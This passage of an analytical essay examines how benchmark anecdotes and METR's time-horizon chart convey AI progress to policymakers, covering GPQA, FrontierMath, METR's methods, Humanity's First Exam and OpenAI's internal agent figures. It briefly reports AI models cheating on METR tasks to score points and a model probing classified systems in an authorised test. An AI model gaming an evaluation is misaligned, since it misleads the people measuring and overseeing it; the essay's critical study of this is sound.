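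One example concerns GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts scored 65%. Karnofsky writes that an AI scored 59.5% only four months after the test came out, and that OpenAI's o1 clearly beat the experts less than three months later. The first AI was Claude 3 Opus, which answered each question 32 times and was graded on its most common answer, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3*. When it answered each question once, it scored about 50%, which Anthropic called "somewhat short" of the experts. Both of Claude's scores are for GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of the 448 questions.

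The dates are also wrong. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) is dated 12 September, about six months after Claude 3 Opus came out. Karnofsky may have mixed up two models, since Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* gives a single-answer score of 59.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out that June. AI took about ten months from the test's publication to beat the experts, while the essay implies less than seven. Ten months is still very quick, so the correction weakens his argument only slightly.

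A before-and-after pair of recent GPQA scores would now give the opposite impression, that AI has stopped improving. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a ranking from September, a Gemini model from February has the top score, 95.45%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol has 95.20%. The scores are this close because the test has become too easy to show much improvement.

Karnofsky also mentions FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems on which the best score rose from 2% to around 25%. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the test on 8 November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for its o3 model, as The Decoder reported. Between those dates, the best score doubled every eleven and a half days on average. At the same pace, it would have reached 100% by 12 January 2025.

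The six weeks between those dates are the time between two announcements, and the models that scored 2% were already in use when the test came out. The "after" score is also doubtful. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, published its own results on 18 April 2025 and found that o3 scored only about 10%. A rise from 2% to 10% between November and April is a doubling every 69 days, six times slower than the first calculation.

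BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes several possible reasons for the gap from Epoch AI. OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, or run o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, but people repeated the higher one.

OpenAI had also paid for the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the company commissioned 300 of the questions and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Karnofsky was unlikely to have taken this into account, because the dispute over it began after his essay appeared.

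His story about an economics exam holds up better. The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on a midterm and bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later, a reader ran the same exam on GPT-4. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, "to my surprise and no small dismay", Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Matthew Barnett, who had taken the other side of the bet, reran the exam with one attempt per question and no hints, and his *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* reports a score of 66, still an A. Caplan had wondered whether the answers had leaked into GPT-4's training data, but his *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it then scored 74 out of 90 on a new exam, where 50 was enough for an A.

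This is a good pair because it uses the same exam and grading scale and includes some repetition, but it covers only one professor's exam. In April 2023 the economist Steven Landsburg tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions from his own course at the University of Rochester. They scored zero and four out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. Much the same two models went from a D to an A in the other economics course. The two courses are like the hard and middling tasks in the logistic example. A policymaker's idea of the pace would be very different depending on which result they heard.

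Karnofsky chose his stories from cases in which someone declared a task beyond AI and soon turned out to be wrong. He doesn't say how many such claims held up, so readers can't work out what share were wrong. His review of 21 benchmarks from Stanford's AI Index partly makes up for this, because he didn't choose the list. He reports that AI was at or near human level on eight and well behind on three. The other ten had no human score. He also points out that people tend to design benchmarks to be neither easy nor out of reach for current systems. If scores follow a logistic curve as ability rises, such tests start near the steep part, so they will show rapid gains even if ability is rising at an ordinary pace.

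He goes further and says that progress on benchmarks is accelerating, and a rough calculation supports this. In ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to below 5% in 2015, a gain of about 0.4 logits a year. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 35.7% and o1 scored 77.3%, a gain of 1.8 logits. That is about 2.2 logits a year measured from GPQA's release in November 2023, or 1.2 measured from GPT-4's release that March. Both rates are much faster than ImageNet's, although a one-logit gain in image recognition may not be comparable with a one-logit gain on GPQA.

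### What can change between "before" and "after"

Testing conditions often change along with the model, and short examples rarely have room for details such as the number of tries. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o averaged 12% on a 2024 mathematics exam for strong high-school students. Its successor o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when the most common of 64 answers counted, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000. A briefer could truthfully say that AI had gone from 12% to 74% or from 12% to 93%, but the second pair compares a score from one try per problem with a score from 1,000.

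Tools and computing budget have similar effects. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lets models write and run code and use up to a million tokens (pieces of text) on each problem. A chatbot with the same model would do worse if it had to answer at once without a calculator. Prompts also matter, and differences between them can favor the older model. When Anthropic compared models on grade-school mathematics, Claude 3 Opus scored 95% with no worked examples, while the older GPT-4's 92% came from a test with five.

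The older system may also have been tested less thoroughly, because companies have more reason to get the best out of a model they are launching than out of a rival's. Anthropic, for example, lists no GPQA score for GPT-4 with 32 answers per question. Comparing GPT-4's single-answer score of 35.7% with Claude 3 Opus's 32-answer score of 59.5% gives a gain of 24 points, but the gain is 15 points when both models give a single answer.

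The "before" score can also change. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's 3 September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. In one comparison, the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% at 5:17 p.m. and 83% by the time of the article. If Astra's score stayed the same, its lead would have grown by nearly ten points between the first two snapshots. OpenAI told Fortune that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal.

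Sometimes the test changes between the two scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so a difference between an old score and a new one would partly reflect the corrected questions. Karnofsky avoids a similar mistake with SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, by comparing scores on the original version. The best score rose from under 5% to 22% in about a year, a doubling every five to six months. AI could also solve just over half of a smaller, cleaned-up version, but pairing that score with the original 5% would cut the implied doubling time to under four months.

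In another of Karnofsky's stories, the model may not have changed. A technology entrepreneur offered $10,000 to anyone who could get a general-purpose language model to complete a reasoning task he had designed, and someone claimed the money two days later. A company is unlikely to have built a much better model in those two days. The prize more probably gave people a reason to try harder with existing models. The result is good evidence that the entrepreneur had underestimated those models, but almost no evidence of how fast they were improving.

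## What systematic measurements say about the rate

The best-known attempt to measure how fast AI is improving is a chart by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It shows the length of task that the best AI models can complete, measured by the time a person needs for it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped to catalyse the campaign to slow AI down, whose supporters include Senator Sanders.

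METR's method avoids many of the problems with before-and-after pairs. It covers dozens of models instead of two, gives them largely the same tasks and counts their failures. It still requires choices that affect the answer more than most people who share the chart realise.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, usually about four times in all. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

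METR then connects an AI model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts the setup using a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model scored points by cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the model's log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the model's *50% time horizon* is 2^(α/β) minutes. When p is 80%, the left side is ln 4 (about 1.39), so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

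When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover the curve. The first horizon is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.57. The curve gives GPT-5 roughly an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task, 36% for a task of four and a half hours, and 26% for one that takes a person a full working day.

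GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its reliability varies from task to task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, every run had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

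The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it to be how long the AI can work by itself. A model that completes a two-hour task usually does so several times faster than a person. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, because someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

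### Why the trend is firmer than the horizons

The human times could be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably longer than an insider would need. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR pays its testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for the fastest time. This encourages them to hurry, which would shorten the times.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

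This is because the formula for the doubling time depends only on the ratio of "after" to "before". If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio doesn't change. To distort the trend, an error has to be proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which might cause such an error, and asks METR for the data to check.

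METR's chart is better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how capable it is at a given time. An AI that METR estimates to have a two-hour horizon might actually have a horizon of one hour or four, and the estimated doubling time could still be right. Capability anecdotes, by contrast, are better evidence of what AI can do than of the rate of progress.

### From seven months to less than four

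METR has published three main estimates of the doubling time, each shorter than the last. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks came from HCAST, a large collection of software tasks; RE-Bench, a few day-long machine-learning research problems; and a set of very short tasks, many of which take a person only seconds.

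In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated the doubling time again, over three periods:

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
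|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR didn't run its oldest models again, so the 197 days includes old estimates for them. It rounds both figures in the top row to seven months, though they are closer to six and a half.)

The choice of starting year affects the estimated growth rate more than the choice of tasks does. On the revised suite, a doubling time of 197 days means that horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about sevenfold for 131 days and 17-fold for 89 days. Someone briefing policymakers could quote any of the three from the same table. Progress on these tasks probably sped up, because the later periods have shorter doubling times on both suites. However, the figures for the period since 2024 are based on few models, and METR gives no margin of error for them.

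The new tasks also changed METR's estimates for models it had already measured. Its estimate for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Comparing only these two models therefore gives a doubling time of 6.2 months on the old suite and 4.9 months on the new one.

METR suspects that the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, though it considers the new suite better overall. The agreement between the two versions is weaker support than it seems. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the versions share 155 tasks, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first.

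On 20 November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added some open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than any in the earlier suites. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main results from The Information: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would be tenfold growth in a year. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

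The January and November estimates don't reliably show whether progress sped up or slowed down, because METR changed the tasks in between and the set of models had grown. The drop from 4.3 months (131 days) in January to 3.6 months in November looks like an acceleration. But METR also reported 89 days, or 2.9 months, in January for models since 2024, and starting from that figure would suggest a slowdown.

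### Too few long tasks

The estimates are least certain for the best models, which policymakers most want to know about. shash42's *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the leading models' horizons for most of that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that took two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. Most of those six tasks were cybersecurity contests. The post argued that a company could raise its models' horizons a good deal by training them on such contests, even without meaning to.

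It also argued that the exponential trend might come from the logistic curve itself. This argument is weaker. A METR employee replied with a fit using a different curve, and the horizons still grew exponentially. Another commenter estimated the horizons using only tasks of similar length, without assuming any overall shape, and got wider margins of error but much the same trend.

The commenters had a better argument about the units. On one count, o3 succeeded on 66% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 on 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 75%. METR originally estimated their time horizons at 94, 138 and 289 minutes. The score therefore rose by nine percentage points while the time horizon tripled. The tripling reflects a real gain, since METR chose tasks whose lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and each further gain in the score means succeeding at much longer tasks. But a sceptic who plotted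 the percentages would give a very different impression of the same tests from an enthusiast who plotted the minutes.

The margins of error are wide as well. On the revised suite, METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite was nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at almost every task, there are few failures to show where its success rate drops below 50%, so the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks.

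In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The November suite was meant to help with this, but longer tasks are expensive to time. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite.

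### A tenfold increase can be easy or hard

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve f(log₂(t)), which can rise steeply in some places and gently in others, and fitted its shape to the data.

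The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

A briefer might say that AI went from four-minute to fifteen-minute tasks in a year. The time horizon has nearly quadrupled, but the model's chances of success may have improved only slightly at each task length. A later rise from one hour to four would usually reflect a much larger gain.

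The new curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did, with most of the improvement for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same answers. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. They suggest that METR may inadvertently have been estimating models' general ability at software tasks instead of a length of time. They don't dispute the exponential growth that METR observed, but they don't assume the straight line will continue past the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. If the curve is flat again somewhere beyond that, AI could quickly go through a few doublings of its time horizon without becoming much better.

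Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, thinks the difficulty affects every measure of AI. A degree Celsius is the same change in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a comparable unit for AI capability. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If Lewis is right, "AI capability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning, though "the length of software tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially" does.

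### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Once models score near the top of a benchmark, as they did on GPQA at around 95%, it can no longer show much further progress. Researchers usually switch to a harder benchmark, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale by using models tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI publishes the result as the *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

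The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. For example, take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, a hard one with a difficulty of 4, and a slope of 1 for both:

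| Model | Capability | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| Second | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| Third | 5 | 99% | 73% |

On the combined scale, each model is two units better than the one before, even though the third model gains only four points over the second on the easy benchmark and 46 on the hard one. Researchers do not have to test every model on every benchmark, so they can add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate, provided that they test some models on both the old and the new ones.

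The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that the units mean nothing outside the index. "Two points better" is harder to explain to a committee than "four hours instead of two". The scale also omits whatever the benchmarks leave out, and companies train their models for many of the skills that raise benchmark scores.

The index has risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before. METR found that scores on AECI, a related index of Anthropic's models, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for METR's estimate, which is relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

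METR thinks that AI's help with research probably caused most of this acceleration. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders have only a chart of a few models, and the trend depends on how they draw the lines. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), posted two days later, redraws the chart with no trend lines, with public models only and with different model families. One version, which fits the points well, has a sudden jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. There are too few points to tell how much of the change was a jump and how much was a lasting acceleration, and the two would lead to quite different forecasts.

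### When the chart becomes an anecdote

Few people see METR's chart with its margins of error and its list of tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly posted screenshots of it on X, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. It quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." A single number or new point taken from the chart has the same weaknesses as a demonstration on a laptop.

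Accounts of AI measurements often leave out what was measured. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. METR had measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, at which AI succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks twice as long isn't twice as good at writing letters, and its overall success rate on METR's own tasks may be only a few points higher.

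Earlier and later estimates can also get mixed up in summaries. In November 2026, MIT Technology Review, which has called METR's time horizon chart the most misunderstood graph in AI, attributed the misreadings to the complexity of the chart's measures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises that article, then says that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is close to METR's later estimate for models since 2023. A reader who compared four months with November's figure of 3.6 months would think the pace had barely changed since the chart first came out.

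A single new data point can cause as much confusion. When METR published GPT-5's results, its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20, and a commenter on tdo's post took this as strong evidence against a forecast of ever-faster growth. GPT-5's 50% horizon was then about 49% longer than that of o3, OpenAI's previous leading model. Five months later, METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% using a new task suite, a larger change than GPT-5's original lead over o3.

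Opus 4.6 gave people the opposite impression. Anthropic released it two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, compared with a little over five for the older model. Those estimates imply a doubling every 2.1 months, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from no improvement to a doubling every three weeks, even without counting the uncertainty about Opus 4.5. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but headlines don't have room to explain that much uncertainty.

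A briefer can avoid most of this by saying that since 2023, the length of software tasks that the best AI completes half the time has doubled about every four months. That one sentence gives the starting date, the kind of task and the success rate, all of which "AI doubles every four months" leaves out.

### Checkable work and judgment

The best-supported rate is for software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon on these tasks doubled every six to seven months. For models released between 2023 and the start of 2026, METR's central estimate of the doubling time is 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161, which corresponds to growth of between fivefold and elevenfold a year. The trend held with different fitted curves, different testing software and corrections to the human times. The 3.6-month doubling time from November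 is consistent with it but deserves less weight, because so many of the human times used to calculate it are estimates.

Progress probably sped up around 2024, at least in the subjects that companies have concentrated on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all of them dominated by programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both subjects, so companies can train models by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare.

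There is good evidence that AI is improving at other checkable work, but less agreement about how fast. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the time horizons were at very different levels. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The method ranked models well, but the horizons depended on which people set the standard and which problems were included. For questions about videos, METR found that the time people needed was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed, so a time horizon there would mean little.

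METR's tasks are less messy than ordinary office work. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or reliance on outside context. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average score is 3.2 and that no task scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that time horizons on real research work are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

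The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR to use in its research, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at the design task. The best efforts a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", and those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". This improvement can't be converted into a doubling time because it is a change from one verbal grade to another on very few tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

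## Where vivid examples overstate progress

Vivid examples usually make AI look more capable than it is in everyday use. Presenters show policymakers a model's best work, a result from a controlled test, or a figure repeated without the conditions it depends on. These examples don't necessarily exaggerate the rate of progress as well.

### One success and sixteen in a row

A model's *ceiling* is the best it can do on a kind of task, and its *floor* is what it does reliably across repeated tries and small changes to the question. Demonstrations mostly show something near the ceiling. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the floor in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

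The team, from Google and Google DeepMind, began with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kind. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Four people then attempted each question without a calculator or other tools, and the team dropped it unless three of them got it right. Each remaining question has three variants, which change names, layout or other details but need the same skill. The full set has 544 questions in 136 groups of four.

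The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and worked out how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on 16 in a row.

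Some of this drop is expected, because even a model that rarely makes mistakes has 16 chances to make one. If Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 tries right only 70% of the time. It does better because its errors are concentrated on the same few questions. Given four chances at a question instead of one, its score rises only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so it nearly always gets a question right every time or wrong every time.

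Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they nearly always gave at least one right answer among the 16 for a question. That test is lenient, since a right answer to any of the four variants counts. Astra seems unable to answer about 11 of the 544 questions. On average across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right. An office can discover the first kind of failure by testing a tool before relying on it, but the second kind may not show up until later.

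Reliability matters most for long jobs. If an AI agent gets each step of a 20-step job right 97.8% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will finish the job without an error only 64% of the time.

Two AI judges attributed 73% and 72% of the wrong answers to misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon think for longer raised its consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. People, by contrast, were most accurate on pictures. A lawmaker who has just watched a model do advanced mathematics will naturally assume that it can count the keys on a ring, because any person who could do the mathematics could also count the keys.

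Other tests have found the same weakness. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. These models are older than most of those in Humanity's First Exam, so newer ones may do better. METR (2026) reported in a January note on the limits of its method that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because of poor perception.

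However, Humanity's First Exam is itself a collection of selected failures. A question was included only if at least one model got it wrong, so 85.8% doesn't measure how reliably the best models handle everyday requests. The comparison with people is also weaker than the name of the test suggests. On the 136 original questions, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' score on a single try, even though the team had dropped any question that two of the four people got wrong. The team didn't ask people to answer the variants or to repeat a question. A person with a 90.8% chance of getting each of four questions right would get all four right only 68% of the time if the errors were independent. The exam is good evidence that models are less reliable than their best answers suggest, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people.

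### What agents finish at OpenAI

METR's tasks are tidier than most office work, and so are the tasks in most demonstrations. Better evidence about ordinary work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which covers tasks that the company's own researchers gave to AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

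| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention varied a great deal by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A briefer could give policymakers very different impressions by demonstrating one kind of work or the other, even if both demonstrations were honest.

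Summaries can easily omit the qualifier "without human intervention". According to the summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". But that 75% counts as a failure any task that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in even once. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had needed at least one intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, so agents finished more than twice as many of these tasks when help was allowed as they did alone. The September success charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI, which may have made the agents look better than they were.

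Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. If researchers delegated only the two kinds of work above, and agents didn't improve at either, moving a fifth of all tasks from writing code to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by about 11 points. The full rise of 23 points would require moving 43% of all tasks, which seems like a lot for seven months. The rise could also understate progress, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

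Figures on AI use are even more striking and harder to interpret. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that use of coding agents had risen by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The agents may still have been useful, since experiments need computing power as well as code, but the number of experiments clearly didn't grow in proportion to agent use.

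People can misjudge how much AI helps even in their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. They had expected the tools to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed that they had been faster. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. In February 2026, METR said that AI was probably making developers faster by then, but that its follow-up data were weak, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

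### Is the gap really 133-fold?

Naam, whose criticism of METR-based forecasts rests partly on OpenAI's figures, compares how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time in different settings. He extrapolates from benchmark scores to METR's scale and gets 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

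The 12-minute figure is plausible. A curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for October, would reach 80% at around 16 minutes. This estimate places the two rates at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale.

The 26.7-hour figure is more doubtful because it was converted from an index of other benchmarks, and METR had already warned that its own measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 133-fold ratio also seems to compare OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company. Naam's ratios for matched models are fairer, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

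Even when the models are matched, "success" means different things at METR and OpenAI. On METR's tasks nobody is there to help, so the agent either finishes or fails. At OpenAI a researcher can step in at any time, perhaps just to save an hour, and the task then no longer counts as a success without intervention, even though the agent might have finished it alone.

Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam takes up in an addendum. METR times its tasks mostly with people who completed them, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that nobody could fix. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to meet an 80% threshold overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can meet that threshold on tasks of any length.

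The gap is smaller with a 50% threshold. The same rough curve puts OpenAI's internal 50% horizon in October at about 2.2 hours. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, roughly 18 times as long.

These differences make the exact ratio unreliable, but they probably don't explain the whole gap, and one of them makes it look too small. Researchers presumably delegate work they expect agents to do well, so a random sample of their work would give an even shorter horizon. METR says it mostly designs tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two, and it doesn't present them as a sample of real work either. Naam is therefore right that a horizon of many hours is a poor guide to how long a job someone can safely hand to an agent. His further argument, that progress is much slower than the forecasts assume, needs evidence from more than one date.

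### How a security test became a break-in

A result can also become exaggerated as people repeat it. The website 5 Calls gives Americans scripts for phoning their representatives. Its page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, with text by ControlAI, tells them that Anthropic's strongest model "broke into nearly all of the agency's classified systems within hours" during an authorised security test, but doesn't name the agency.

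At a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA), as his source. Twelve days later, an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the systems together and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

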